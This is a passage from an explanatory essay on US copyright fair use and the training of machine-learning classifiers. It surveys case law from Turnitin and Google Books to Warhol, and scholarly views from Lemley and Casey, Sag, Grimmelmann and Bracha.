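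The students' best argument about the market was that Turnitin could make an archived essay worthless to websites that sell essays to cheats, since the software would recognise it. The argument failed on the facts because the students had testified that they would never sell to those sites. The court also rejected it in principle, because Turnitin would suppress demand for the essay without replacing it, and copyright protects authors only against replacement. Similarly, a harsh review can destroy a book's sales without infringing its copyright.

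That reasoning suits classifiers well. A spam filter may ruin the market for some marketing emails, but it doesn't replace them as something to read. Turnitin also kept far more of the works than most classifiers do, since a large network can't store its whole training set. If a company may store complete essays to produce a percentage, it is hard to see why a typical network that keeps less should be treated worse.

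Still, Turnitin differed from a trained classifier in a way that might matter to a judge. It only looked for matching text, whereas a model trained on graded essays to grade new ones learns about writing, and the features it finds may include good sentences and clear structure. The model's developer could argue, probably correctly, that no author owns these general qualities, but could hardly argue that the use is unrelated to what the essays express.

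According to Loeb & Loeb's *AV et al v iParadigms LLC* (2008), a law firm's summary of the trial ruling, the trial court found that Turnitin's archiving protected the future value of students' papers by stopping others from passing them off as their own. A photographer gets no such benefit when a photo is used to train a stop-sign detector. The students also had no legitimate buyer for archiving rights, whereas a stock-photo agency may already sell licences for training. The Fourth Circuit never had to decide how much a lost licence of that kind should count against fair use.

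### Searching the text of millions of books

The Second Circuit addressed the licence question directly in *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust*. HathiTrust is a repository for digital copies of library books, which thirteen universities announced in 2008, according to Proskauer's *Second Circuit Finds Fair Use Doctrine Protects Digital Book Scanning*. Its software searched the full text of every book. Unless the copyright owner had agreed to more, users saw only the page numbers where their search term appeared and how often it appeared on each page, but none of the text, according to the court's opinion, *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Hathitrust* (2014).

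HathiTrust's lawyers relied on the thumbnail decisions, according to Authors Alliance's *HathiTrust Wins Big Victory for Authors in Authors Guild Case* (2014). The court agreed that the search function was fair use and called a searchable database a "quintessentially transformative use". According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, this was because a list of search results differs in purpose and meaning from the page it comes from. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, also complained that the universities kept a duplicate server and two sets of backup tapes, but EFF, a digital-rights group, reports that the court did not consider this excessive. A developer who keeps several copies of a training set on different machines could cite that point.

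In *Success has many copies* (2014), law professor Rebecca Tushnet highlights the HathiTrust court's statement that market harm counts only when the new use substitutes for the original. The plaintiffs had argued that they could have sold licences for search and that HathiTrust had deprived them of the fees. The court replied that a lost fee counts only if the use replaces the book, which a search index doesn't do. This may be the most useful statement in these cases for developers of classifiers, since lost fees for training licences would not count as harm wherever the classifier doesn't substitute for the works.

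Google's project was larger and commercial, and it showed users more of the text. Judge Chin, who decided the case in the trial court in 2013, found that Google had scanned more than twenty million books since 2004 and given digital copies to the libraries that had lent the books. Google also displayed snippets, each about an eighth of a page, around the search term. It blocked some snippets on every page and one whole page in ten to prevent anyone from assembling a complete book. Researchers working for the plaintiffs spent weeks trying and recovered about 16 per cent of a book on average.

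The Second Circuit ruled for Google in 2015. Judge Pierre Leval wrote the opinion, and ARL, an association of research libraries, points out that he had coined the phrase "transformative use" in a 1990 article. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that he expected the search function to cause "some loss of sales" but thought the snippets too short and disjointed to replace the books. He gave the example of a student who needs the year in which Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. A biographer may lose a sale if a snippet supplies the year, but the biographer doesn't own that fact. A stop-sign detector uses facts in the same way.

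Google also published statistics on how often words appeared in books from different periods. According to the law firm Banner Witcoff's *Google Books Affirmed as Fair Use*, the court found this use transformative too. It is the closest use in these cases to training, because Google's computers processed the full text of millions of works and kept word counts, which are what a simple spam filter learns from. But the statistics were a side feature of the search service, and the court discussed them only briefly.

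The Authors Guild then asked the Supreme Court, in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2015), whether a use must produce new expression to be transformative. In April 2016, the Court declined to hear the case and gave no view on the question.

### Where the protection stops

Twenty years before HathiTrust, the Second Circuit ruled against fair use in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), by two votes to one. Researchers at the oil company Texaco photocopied articles from scientific journals it subscribed to and kept the copies in their own files. The parties agreed to try the case on eight articles that one chemist had copied. The court found the copying unfair even though nobody outside Texaco saw the copies and the company sold fuel and chemicals, not articles. The chemist kept the articles to read and consult, which is what journals are for. The copying also cost publishers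 fees, because they already sold permission to photocopy through a central agency, the Copyright Clearance Center.

In Texaco, the court saw that counting every lost licence fee would be circular, so it counted only fees from markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. An unlicensed use loses the owner a fee only if the owner was entitled to one. Publishers and photo agencies now cite this reasoning in support of a training-licence market. Whether it helps them against a classifier depends on the first fair use factor, the purpose and character of the use. If a court regards training as a different purpose, the lost fees are irrelevant under HathiTrust. If not, they count under Texaco, and the agencies' case becomes stronger as they sell more licences.

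In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the same court distinguished helping users find a work from delivering it to them. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and made the recordings searchable by their captions. For about $500 a month, clients could search for a word and then watch, save or email unlimited clips of up to ten minutes each. Fox challenged only the service that delivered clips, not the search function. The court found that service somewhat transformative because it let clients find and watch what they needed efficiently. It still ruled the service unfair, because clients could see practically everything they wanted from Fox's programmes and TVEyes took the revenue that Fox could have earned by licensing them.

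A developer could cross the same line by adding a feature that displays training works. For example, a hospital's software might score a scan for signs of disease and also display the most similar scans from its training set. The score resembles a page number in HathiTrust, but the displayed scans are copies of the works, and the developer would need a separate defense for displaying them.

The Supreme Court found fair use in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), but much of its reasoning is hard to apply to photographs. When Google built Android, it copied about 11,500 lines of the Java programming platform so that programmers who knew Java could write for phones using familiar commands. The lines were in the finished product, so this was not intermediate copying. The six justices who sided with Google, out of eight, began with the nature of the work. They stressed that the lines mainly organised commands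 and were further from the core of copyright than most computer programs. Google had taken about 0.4 per cent of the platform, for use on a new kind of device. A developer who has copied complete, creative photographs can cite the Court's openness to new technology, but little of its reasoning on the nature of the work or the amount copied.

### How Warhol changed the first factor

Before 2023, courts often asked whether the defendant's work had a new meaning or message, and finding one could almost decide the case. The trial judge in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* ruled for the foundation because Warhol had turned a vulnerable-looking Prince into an icon. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that a new meaning is not enough on its own and that a court must look at the particular use the owner complains about.

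In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid Lynn Goldsmith $400 to let an artist use her photograph of Prince as a reference for a single illustration. The artist was Warhol, who made sixteen images from it. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine's publisher paid the Warhol Foundation $10,000 to put one of them on the cover of a commemorative issue, and Goldsmith got nothing. Copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, so the Court considered only the 2016 licence and expressed no opinion on whether Warhol could fairly make the images or a museum could show them.

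Under the new approach, a court asks how far the purpose of the use differs from that of the original. If the two purposes are the same or very similar and the use is commercial, the first factor will probably weigh against fair use, unless the defendant has some other justification for copying. The Court explained justification in two senses. In the broad sense, a distinct purpose justifies a use because it serves the aims of copyright without replacing the original. In the narrow sense, the defendant must show that copying this particular work was reasonably necessary to achieve the new purpose, as a parodist has to imitate a song to mock it. The narrow sense matters most when the two purposes are close or the new work might substitute for the old.

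Goldsmith's photograph and the magazine cover shared a purpose, so the foundation needed a justification in the narrow sense, but it offered none. The Court contrasted the cover with Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans. Those paintings comment on consumer culture, while the design they copy exists to sell soup.

The change does little to weaken the argument for most classifiers, which express nothing and so never relied on a new meaning or message. The search and plagiarism-detection decisions were already based on function, so they fit the new test fairly easily. They also remain in use. Syfert's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust*, an automated citation index, lists a 2026 Tenth Circuit decision that cites *HathiTrust* for the point that a search tool didn't substitute for books.

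The Connectix decision looks more vulnerable. The court found the use transformative mainly because the engineers had written new code, but people used both the Virtual Game Station and the PlayStation to play PlayStation games. Today Connectix would probably have to rely on its justification that nobody could learn how the BIOS worked without copying it. The Sega decision survives for the same reason. A developer whose classifier does the same job as the works it was trained on would also need a justification in the narrow sense, and needing many examples doesn't explain why it had to copy the plaintiff's.

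Under Warhol, showing that one use of a training set is fair also may not protect later uses. If a developer uses the same photographs to train a road-sign detector this year and an image generator the next, a court could find one use fair and the other not.

### The rule and its gaps

Together, the decisions support the rule that someone may copy whole works without permission, even for profit, if the copying serves a purpose clearly different from that of the works, takes no more than that purpose requires, and gives the public nothing that could replace the works. If the purposes are similar, the copier needs a good reason for taking those particular works. Most classifiers seem to satisfy this rule more easily than Google Books did, since Google displayed passages from the books.

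But none of these cases concerned a trained model. The courts knew what each product contained, because Turnitin and HathiTrust stored complete texts and Accolade's games included a few bytes of Sega's code. They didn't have to decide whether a network that has memorised a rare photograph contains a copy of it. They also didn't have to decide whether learning from a work, as opposed to searching or matching it, is a purpose of its own or just a step towards the finished model's purpose. Warhol's focus on the particular use suggests looking at the finished model's purpose, which favours fair use for a stop-sign detector but weighs against it for a system built to do the plaintiff's job.

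Most of the successful defendants also offered something that the copyright owners didn't sell. Kelly had no search engine, the students had no plagiarism checker and the authors had no index of twenty million books. The clear exceptions are Accolade and Connectix, which competed with the companies whose code they had copied, but both relied on the fact that the software was distributed in a form people couldn't read. A developer whose classifier competes with the owner of its training data therefore has much less support from precedent than one whose product is unrelated to the owner's business.

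## What do Lemley and Casey argue in "Fair Learning"?

The defendants who won those cases copied works to study, index or match them, and none of them trained a model. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, and Bryan Casey, then a fellow at the university's centre for automotive research, wrote *Fair Learning* to argue for extending that protection to machine learning. They finished the first draft in January 2020. They open with a generator, MuseNet, which could play a Mozart concerto in the style of Katy Perry, but most of their examples are classifiers, and their argument fits classifiers best.

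### What the developer wants from the photograph

A self-driving car has to recognise stop signs, so its developer copies photographs of them. Lemley and Casey point out that the developer wants the stop signs in the pictures and has no interest in the angle or light the photographers chose. A mapmaking company wants to know where the roads are and which ones are one-way, not which colours an earlier mapmaker chose. A face-recognition company wants to know what somebody looks like in different lights, with and without a beard.

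(They write as if the machines themselves wanted things, and cheerfully admit in a footnote that machines don't. This makes little difference in court, because the defendant is the developer.)

Lemley and Casey argue that because copyright leaves facts and ideas free, it should excuse a computer that copies a whole picture to learn them. A patent gives its owner control over any use of the invention, while copyright covers only certain acts, such as copying, distributing and publicly performing a work. Reading a book, looking at a picture and telling a friend what you learned from it are not among those acts, so a person who learns what a stop sign looks like from a photograph needs no permission and no defence. A computer can't look at the photograph without copying it. The right to stop copying therefore lets the owner stop machines from learning, even when they are learning facts that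 copyright is supposed to leave free.

Courts already have some ways to keep facts free. They give factual works weak protection, so that only a nearly identical copy infringes. And when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, they protect none of them, a rule known as merger. But both rules depend on the kind of work the plaintiff made. The photographs and novels in a training set mostly have full protection, so neither rule helps the developer much. The difficulty is that what the law protects in a work differs from what the defendant wanted from it. Lemley and Casey put their question under fair use, which lets a court consider what the defendant wanted.

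They would change how a court handles each factor:

- **Purpose.** If the developer copied a work to learn from its unprotected parts, the use should be presumptively fair under the first factor. The court would start from that position, and the owner would have to give it a reason to move.
- **Nature of the work.** Judges normally ask whether the work is factual or creative. That favours a novelist whose book helped to train a program that tells French from Spanish, although the program's developer needed only the spelling. Lemley and Casey would have the court ask what the developer wanted from the novel.
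- **Amount copied.** Taking the whole work shouldn't count against a developer whose machine can only learn by processing the whole work.
- **Market.** This factor should defeat the defence only if the use directly interferes with the work's core market, which for a photograph means people who want the photograph. A lost fee for a training licence is not enough. Otherwise an owner could make almost any use unfair by offering to sell a licence for it.

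Lemley and Casey acknowledge that this argument "doesn't actually show up explicitly in the case law", which seems right. Judge Reinhardt came closest in the Sega case, but the code there could not be read without copying it. The search and plagiarism decisions compared the purpose of the defendant's product with the purpose of the work, and one can agree with all of them without asking what the defendant wanted from the work. The two questions usually have the same answer, but not always.

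### Millions of owners

The policy argument starts with the number of people a developer would have to pay. Buying a licence from whoever compiled a collection doesn't solve the problem, because infringement doesn't depend on fault. A developer who paid in good faith is still liable if the compiler never had the photographers' permission. Lemley and Casey conclude that letting owners sue would not get them paid. Developers would instead train on less data or give up. The owners' case would also be weakened by the fact that their own claims had kept the licensing market they were suing over from forming. Only companies such as Google and Facebook, which had already collected the data for other permitted purposes, could keep competing.

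Lemley had argued in earlier work that a copyright owner who relies on lost licence fees should have to give up any claim to an injunction, a court order stopping the use. That makes sense, since someone who complains only of an unpaid fee doesn't need an injunction. But Lemley and Casey note that this would leave statutory damages in place, and at up to $150,000 a work those could be ruinous. Judges can't change that without Congress.

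Lemley and Casey don't treat licensing as impossible in every industry. They mention ASCAP and BMI, the societies that collect fees for songwriters, and say that something similar might one day exist for training sets, though not soon. According to Legal.io's written account of a talk Lemley gave on 21 May 2026 for Stanford Law School's *AI Initiative Speaker Series*, he expects licensing markets in concentrated industries such as music but finds it much harder to imagine one for the whole internet. With billions of images, even a large pool of royalties might give each creator only a tiny payment. He also warned that the licensing deals AI companies are now signing could weaken the fair use defence for later companies, which will find it harder to argue that no market exists.

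He was talking about generative models, which need far more data than most classifiers do. The 2021 argument is as strong as it was for a content-moderation model trained on posts by millions of strangers. It is much weaker for a developer who needs 50,000 street photographs, because that developer could try a stock agency or take the pictures with cameras fitted to cars. Lemley and Casey do, however, mention Google's collection of stop-sign pictures as something a rival might be unable to get. A developer who claims that licensing is impossible should therefore expect to have to prove it for its own training set.

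### Safer machines and the wrong tool

Lemley and Casey also argue that wider access to data makes machines work better. A self-driving car trained on too few pictures may miss a stop sign at night in the rain. Face recognition makes more mistakes with racial minorities because it was trained on fewer of their faces, and the remedy is a bigger database or one that deliberately includes more of them. They draw on the legal scholar Amanda Levendowski, who had argued that fair use could make AI less biased.

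Lemley and Casey's main example fits their argument poorly. IBM and the makers of MegaFace, a face-recognition dataset, gathered millions of photographs from outside their own collections, partly to make face recognition more accurate for more kinds of people, and the press attacked them for it. But the people who posted those photographs had released them under Creative Commons licences, which allowed bulk collection, so copyright was not an obstacle. The episode shows that people object to strangers using their faces, a complaint separate from copyright.

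Some critics wanted to use copyright to protect privacy. When the public learned that Clearview AI had collected more than three billion photographs from the internet for a face-recognition service that it licensed to police, the law professor Tim Wu tweeted that the company deserved a class-action copyright lawsuit. Lemley and Casey share some of the worry but think copyright is the wrong tool. They don't explain why at length, but the likely reason is that the copyright in a portrait normally belongs to whoever took it. A photographer could sell a thousand portraits to a surveillance company without asking the people in them, and copyright law wouldn't prevent it. But if the same company scraped a thousand landscapes to train a weather classifier, the photographers could sue even though nobody's privacy had been harmed.

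They add in a footnote that the two popular objections to face recognition conflict. Better data would help address the fear that it makes mistakes, but would make things worse for people who fear it because it is accurate.

Lemley and Casey also don't want training sets to stay secret. For systems that affect public safety or people's rights, such as those used in criminal sentencing or credit rating, they suggest that lawmakers might open databases to regulators or make the owners license them to competitors on reasonable terms. Under a licensing rule, an owner with the only good collection of medical images would have to share it but could charge for it.

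### Why they expected judges to resist

Lemley and Casey warned that courts might reject their argument. A judge applying the four factors mechanically would see a company that copied entire works, changed nothing in them, and did it for money. The plaintiffs would often be individual photographers or writers suing Google or Amazon. Judges also have a strong, sometimes unstated instinct against letting anyone profit from another person's work without paying. A lost licence fee counts as harm only if the owner was entitled to it, which depends on whether the use was fair in the first place. Lemley and Casey feared that judges would resolve this circularity by asking who seemed to deserve to win.

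They could also point to two recent cases, TVEyes and a 2013 case about Meltwater, a news-monitoring service, in which courts had rejected fair use defenses from companies that copied news in bulk to make it searchable. Lemley and Casey thought both cases could be distinguished because the services gave customers sizeable pieces of the originals, but they weren't certain that judges would agree.

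One of Lemley and Casey's worries applies more to classifiers than to generators. The successful defendants in the software and search cases had something new to show the public, such as a video game or a searchable index of books. A stop-sign detector works inside a car and gives the public nothing new to see. A copyright owner could say that its developer merely consumes photographs to build a profitable machine, and should pay for them like any other customer. Defenders of classifiers usually argue that the secrecy of the copying helps their case, but under this argument it would hurt it.

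Judges probably wouldn't find this argument persuasive for long. The Fourth Circuit called Turnitin's use transformative even though the percentage it shows teachers is no more creative than a signal to a car's brakes.

### The singer and the machine that recognises her

Lemley and Casey say that fair use becomes much harder to establish when someone trains a system to use what is expressive about a work, for example to make a song in the style of Ariana Grande. They still don't call such training unfair. People learn to write songs by singing other people's, so the learning might be fair even where the result is not. But they see a program built to produce new songs that sound like Taylor Swift's, or to translate an entire book, as more like a replacement than a transformation.

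They also consider a model that recognises songs resembling Ariana Grande's, which someone might train to catch people who infringe her copyright. This model doesn't worry them. Its developer might copy the same recordings as the maker of the song generator, and the two models might even learn some of the same features, but the recogniser returns a score, which can't compete with her music for listeners. This is why classifiers are their strongest case, even when the developer is interested in the singer's expression.

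One of their exceptions does apply to classifiers. Suppose a company photographs thousands of road junctions, picks out a varied set of 50,000 pictures, and sells the set to carmakers. A rival copies all of it to train its own detector. Lemley and Casey think this is much less likely to be fair, because copyright can protect the selection and arrangement of a collection, and the market for this collection, unlike that for a single holiday photograph, is machine learning. They allow that a rival who wanted as many pictures as possible, and didn't care about the selection, might have an argument under the first factor, but the company would still have lost a sale.

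### Does the purpose test survive Warhol?

Warhol's focus on the purpose of the particular use suits Lemley and Casey, who had been asking about purpose all along.

Lemley and Casey's presumption is harder to defend when the copy and the original serve similar purposes, because the Court then asks for a reason for copying the plaintiff's work in particular. *Fair Learning* explains only why a machine must copy something to learn.

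A student who downloads a pirated chemistry textbook also wants only the facts in it. Under Lemley and Casey's test, the first factor would presumptively favour the student, and only the harm to textbook sales would defeat the defence. They accept something close to this, since they think the Texaco researchers, who photocopied journal articles for the data, had a plausible claim to fair learning. After Warhol, those researchers would probably lose the first factor again, because scientific journals exist to supply data to researchers.

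So it matters what the copied work is for. Nobody publishes a novel to teach a computer French spelling, and few people photograph a street corner to teach drivers about road signs, so a developer who wants only the facts in such works has a different purpose from their creators. But a developer who wants only the facts in a textbook, database or reference work may still have the same purpose as its publisher. Markus Brinsa, a commentator on AI governance, reads the Third Circuit's ruling against ROSS in a similar way in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), where he says the court cared what the model was for.

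*Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, which applies Warhol to the lawsuits against AI companies, reads purpose more broadly and holds that training serves the further purpose of developing new AI. That reading would protect nearly every classifier, but it would also protect a rival's copy of the plaintiff's own product, and Warhol seems to rule out such a general description. In *Copyright's Latent Space*, Ard (2025) doubts that comparing purposes works well for the copying done while training a generative model. Ard argues that copyright law allows people to exploit value that the author didn't contribute, which is close to what Lemley and Casey mean by learning the unprotected parts.

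Lemley regards Warhol as a setback. In a footnote to *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, Lemley (2024) writes that the Court cut back fair use for transformative works, and that the rule against owning ideas therefore matters more. Lemley and Casey had partly prepared for this in *Fair Learning*, where they complained that transformation had displaced the rest of fair use and gave examples of fair copying that transforms nothing, such as taping a television programme at home or handing out copies in a classroom. They wanted judges to accept learning as a lawful purpose in its own right. A developer who relies on that argument today would be asking a court for a new rule, whereas one who argues that training has a different purpose from the original works can cite the search-engine cases.

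### When the developer does want the expression

A developer might build a classifier that grades photographs for beauty by collecting pictures, asking people to score each one from 1 to 10, and training the model to predict the average score. Two photographers may have shot the same harbour on the same day, with one picture scoring 8.1 and the other 3.4. The boats are the same, so the difference has to come from framing, light and timing, which are the choices that copyright protects. The model must respond to those choices to predict the scores well.

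Lemley and Casey argue that fair learning is fair because the value a system gets from a work comes from the part that belongs to the public. This fits a stop sign detector, whose developer loses almost nothing if one photograph of a sign is replaced with a duller photograph of the same sign. But a system that grades photographs for beauty loses its example if a beautiful photograph of a harbour is replaced with a dull one, because a good deal of the value it gets comes from the part that belongs to the photographer.

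The same objection applies to models that grade essays for style, sort songs by mood, or attribute paintings to artists, but it applies little, if at all, to spam filters.

Near the end of "Fair Learning", Lemley and Casey briefly concede that a system which learns to recognise a particular artist's song or painting uses protected expression. But they say that it puts the knowledge to a different, practical use, and that the developer doesn't care which parts copyright protects, so the use "arguably" still has nothing to do with the purpose of copyright. They need the "arguably" because they began by asking whether the developer wanted the expression, and here the developer does. Their defence now depends on what the developer does with the expression afterwards. That is close to the approach of Matthew Sag and other scholars, who ask whether the copied expression ever reaches the public.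 Lemley and Casey had said that these scholars were not focused on the key question.

A better answer may be that the beauty grader learns facts about expression. It might learn that people prefer a horizon that doesn't cut the picture in half, or that they like low sunlight on water. Nobody owns those preferences. The photographer owns the expression in a particular picture of a harbour, and a score of 8.1 reproduces none of it. This answer works less well if most of the training pictures come from one photographer, because the patterns are then hardly general, or if the network has memorised the unusual pictures.

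Kelly's photographs were artistic too, and the search engine won because its thumbnails served a different purpose. The developer of a beauty grader can make the same argument under the first factor without relying on *Fair Learning*, and would probably win it. But the developer loses the presumption and some of the policy case. A developer who needs beautiful pictures needs professional ones, whose owners are easier to find than the millions of people who post snapshots, and are more likely to sell licenses. If the developer then uses the scores to steer an image generator towards pictures that people like, the photographers will have a much stronger complaint.

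### What Lemley has said since

In his 2024 essay, Lemley applies the argument to generative models, citing *Fair Learning* for the claim that copyright law correctly permits training models such as ChatGPT. He and Casey had already argued in 2021 that a program that generates ordinary language needs to know how people put words together, but doesn't need anyone's well-written phrases. Lemley considers the occasional output that resembles a particular work a somewhat harder question.

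The premise is most open to challenge in this extension. Charlesworth (2025) rejects the idea that training takes only unprotected information from the works, and argues that language models store the works through an algorithmic process, so their output depends on the copied material. A classifier's output also depends on its training set, but the objection is much weaker there because the output is a label.

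Lemley seems to have changed his view on competition. In 2021, he and Casey thought fair use was a closer question when a model's output competed with the plaintiff's core market. In the 2026 talk, according to Legal.io, he doubted that competition between AI output and human authors should count against fair use, because copyright gives authors no right to stop new works that merely compete with theirs. The two positions are compatible if the earlier one covers only systems built to imitate a particular artist, but the earlier wording was broader than that.

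He also argued, tentatively, that a model is usually not itself a copy of the works it was trained on, unless it can produce a specific work reliably and repeatedly, as some language models can with much of *Harry Potter*. He compared a model to a person who knows a song by heart and infringes nothing until they reproduce it. A court that followed him could easily find that a classifier is not a copy, even if it has memorised rare photographs, because a classifier in normal use reproduces nothing.

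Lemley has also worked for the companies whose conduct he defends. He was a partner at the law firm Durie Tangri when *Fair Learning* appeared. In the 2024 essay he disclosed that he was representing Stability AI, which makes image generators, and said the opinions were his own. He also represented Meta when the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors sued it over the training of its language model, as Legal Futures' *Lawyer “fires” Meta as client over “descent into Neo-Nazi madness”* reports. He dropped Meta in January 2025 in protest at Mark Zuckerberg's conduct, but wrote that Meta was on the right side of the copyright dispute and that he hoped it would win, according to SFGate's *Prominent Bay Area lawyer skewers Mark Zuckerberg, fires Meta as a client* (2025).

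Both of those clients make generative models, and artists sued Stability AI only in 2023, three years after the first draft of *Fair Learning*. Lemley has argued one side of the question as a lawyer, which is a reason to slightly discount his forecasts of how courts will treat generative models. There is less reason to discount what he and Casey wrote about stop signs.

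## Where do other scholars agree and disagree?

Most other scholars agree with Lemley and Casey that developers may train a stop-sign detector on copyrighted photographs, but they give different reasons. The choice of reason matters mainly in harder cases, where the developer wants the expression in the works, as the maker of a beauty grader does, or where the classifier takes customers from the people who made its training set.

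### Nobody reads the copy

Matthew Sag, a law professor, introduced the idea of non-expressive use more than a decade before *Fair Learning* appeared. Sag (2009), in *Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology*, studied machines that copy works automatically and in bulk as raw material for an index or an algorithm. His four examples were Google's cache of web pages, its image thumbnails, its book scanning, and Turnitin. In each case, he argued, the operator copied whole works without conveying their expression to a human audience. (That is a generous description of the thumbnails, which people did look at.)

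Sag thinks copyright law already limits owners to controlling the communication of their expression to the public, although this limit isn't stated in those terms in any section of the Act. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, and a new work infringes only if it is substantially similar to the expression in the old one. Courts also reject infringement claims based on unpublished drafts, so a screenwriter whose first draft took too much from a novel is usually not liable if the final script doesn't. Sag thinks these rules show that copyright protects authors against substitutes for their expression, and a copy that nobody will ever read, hear or look at can't be a substitute.

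Sag would apply this principle within fair use. A non-expressive use would count as highly transformative under the first factor, copying the whole work would matter little under the third, and the owner would have suffered no legally recognised harm under the fourth. He makes an exception for software, because people ordinarily run programs rather than read them. Without the exception, someone who ran a pirated program could claim to have made a non-expressive use of it. A developer who trains a malware detector on other companies' programs would therefore do better to rely on the Sega decision.

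Writing about text mining, Sag gives the example of counting how often the word "whale" appears in Melville's novel. Melville presumably never counted, so whoever does produces the fact and takes nothing from him. The word frequencies that a spam filter keeps are facts of the same kind, but what a network has memorised of an unusual photograph isn't much like a count.

Under Sag's principle, unlike Lemley and Casey's, the court doesn't have to ask what the developer wanted, which is a clear advantage for the developer. A beauty grader learns from framing and light, but its users see only a score, so Sag's principle protects it. The principle doesn't protect a feature that shows people the training works, such as one in hospital software that displays similar scans.

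Sag also argues from the cost of clearing rights, which he estimated at between one and ten billion dollars for the books in Google's project, before any royalties. A search engine needs nearly complete coverage, so it would be much less useful if it left out works whose owners are hard to find. Most classifiers don't need that coverage, so the cost argument is weaker for their developers. But they can easily let owners opt out, as Sag also suggests, for example by obeying the instructions that websites publish for scrapers. Sag thinks a court should count an effective opt-out in the defendant's favour under the first and fourth factors.

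According to *Non-Expressive Use*, a page on Matthew Sag's website, he and his colleagues presented the idea in friend-of-the-court briefs in the HathiTrust and Google Books cases. The page now includes machine learning among the uses the principle covers, and sums up the principle as "machines that read for us, rather than to us".

### The trouble with ignoring robots

James Grimmelmann (2015), in *Copyright for Literate Robots*, described much the same rule but was uneasy about it. He argued that copyright law had come, almost by accident, to exempt reading by "robots," by which he meant any computer program.

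In Grimmelmann's account, judges combined two lines of cases. The first, which includes Sega, excused copying that only served to extract unprotected information. The second excused reproducing a work unaltered for a new purpose, as when a newspaper printed nearly nude photographs of a beauty-pageant winner because the photographs were themselves the news. Together, these decisions allow anyone to copy a complete work if the copy is used only in a process that doesn't use the work expressively. Grimmelmann considered this "impeccably correct" as a reading of the law in the cases courts had decided.

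He worries that the rule rewards companies for having machines do their reading and for copying on a larger scale. Someone who relayed radio broadcasts to listeners over the telephone was an infringer, while TVEyes, which recorded more than a thousand stations for computers to search, had won in the trial court when he wrote, though it later lost on appeal. The rule also doesn't distinguish good uses from bad ones. Spammers paste scraps of Shakespeare and sports stories into their messages to fool spam filters. If copying by robots is always fair, the law protects both the filter and the spammer's program.

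Grimmelmann also thought the rule favors the wrong kind of reading. A researcher who runs software over a million books pays nothing, while one who reads a few of them closely pays full price, even though copyright law supposedly exists to encourage close reading. He tentatively asked whether it was wise to let AI researchers use everything people have ever written when nobody knew how to control a machine much cleverer than its makers.

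That last worry has little to do with stop signs, but the others apply to classifiers, which were among the main robotic readers when he wrote. His worries are mostly objections to having separate rules for people and machines, and a defendant could accept all of them and still win a particular case.

One of Grimmelmann's footnotes, about a case against Dish Network, may matter more in court. Dish sold video recorders that skipped adverts in television programmes, and it copied programmes at its own facilities to check that the skipping worked. A trial court held that the skipping was fair but that the checking copies were not. Grimmelmann finds this ruling easier to justify if the test is whether a use is non-expressive, partly because Dish's employees watched the copies.

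Classifier developers also employ people who look at the training works. An annotator who draws a box around a stop sign ignores the photograph's lighting, but one who scores harbour photographs from 1 to 10 for beauty is doing what the photographer hoped viewers would do. A photographer could argue that the developer should pay for those viewings even if the training itself is fair. One possible reply comes from Grimmelmann, who thought it should be irrelevant that, as the Fourth Circuit had noted, nobody at iParadigms read the students' essays. If detecting plagiarism is a different purpose, he reasoned, it shouldn't matter whether computers or employees compare the essays. This reply works less well for beauty scores, because the annotators' purpose is close to that of anyone who enjoys photographs.

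### A copy that doesn't infringe at all

A defendant who pleads fair use accepts that the copying would otherwise infringe. In *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production*, Oren Bracha (2024) thinks developers shouldn't need that defense. His article is about generative AI, but he applies the argument to training copies in general.

He separates two questions that courts tend to conflate. The first is whether the case involves expression, which is what copyright protects. The second is how far that protection extends, and fair use belongs here, as a last resort. In his view, claims over training copies fail at the first question. He doesn't deny that they are copies, but he writes that a copy whose expression nobody will experience is no more relevant to copyright than a book used as a doorstop. He imagines a lander that prints a poem on the dark side of the moon, where no one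 will ever see it. He uses the term "physicalist fallacy" for the belief that the printout must infringe simply because it exists.

Someone who reads many historical novels may learn how to write one, and novelists don't claim a right to prevent that. Bracha argues that a machine learns in a comparable way, except that it can't do so without making a copy. On this view, the merger rule should cover the copy because it is inseparable from the learning.

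Courts could reach this result using the test they already apply. To decide whether one work infringes another, they first filter out what copyright doesn't protect, such as ideas and functional elements, then ask whether what the defendant took from the rest makes the two works substantially similar. Bracha would also filter out copying unconnected to anyone's enjoyment of the work, which would leave nothing to compare in the case of training copies.

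One objection is that a bootlegger with a warehouse full of unsold copies infringes even though nobody has read them. Bracha replies that the law doesn't make owners prove that somebody enjoyed each copy, because the proof would be too expensive. That reason applies to bootlegs, which are made to be read, but not to copies that no one is ever meant to read.

If Bracha is right, the difference would show at every stage of a lawsuit:

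- **Burden of proof.** A defendant has to prove fair use, whereas the owner has to prove infringement, including that the defendant took something protected.
- **Timing.** Fair use depends on detailed facts, so a judge can seldom decide it at the start. A claim that involves no protected expression could fail early, before the expensive part.
- **Small developers.** A defence that takes years to establish is worth most to companies that can pay for years of lawyers.
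- **Competition.** The court would never get as far as weighing market harm, and Bracha says outright that competition doesn't matter unless it comes from giving people access to the protected expression.

He uses *Google v. Oracle* as a warning. In 2012, a trial judge held that copyright didn't protect the lines Google had copied. An appeals court reversed that ruling, and the parties then litigated fair use until the Supreme Court decided the case in 2021.

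The fourth consequence is hard to accept when a rival copies a ready-made training set, such as the 50,000 junction photographs sold to carmakers. No driver will see the pictures, so Bracha's argument seems to allow the copying. Lemley and Casey made an exception for this case, and a court applying fair use can do the same.

Courts also have little reason to follow Bracha, who acknowledges that virtually every decision since Sega has assumed that such copies infringe unless they are fair use. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, admired the article but doubted it would convince judges. A commenter there called it wishful thinking, since "of course copies are made", and Bracha replied that he had never denied this. A developer could plead his argument alongside fair use at little extra cost, but it would be reckless to train a model relying on that argument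 alone.

### Who loses customers?

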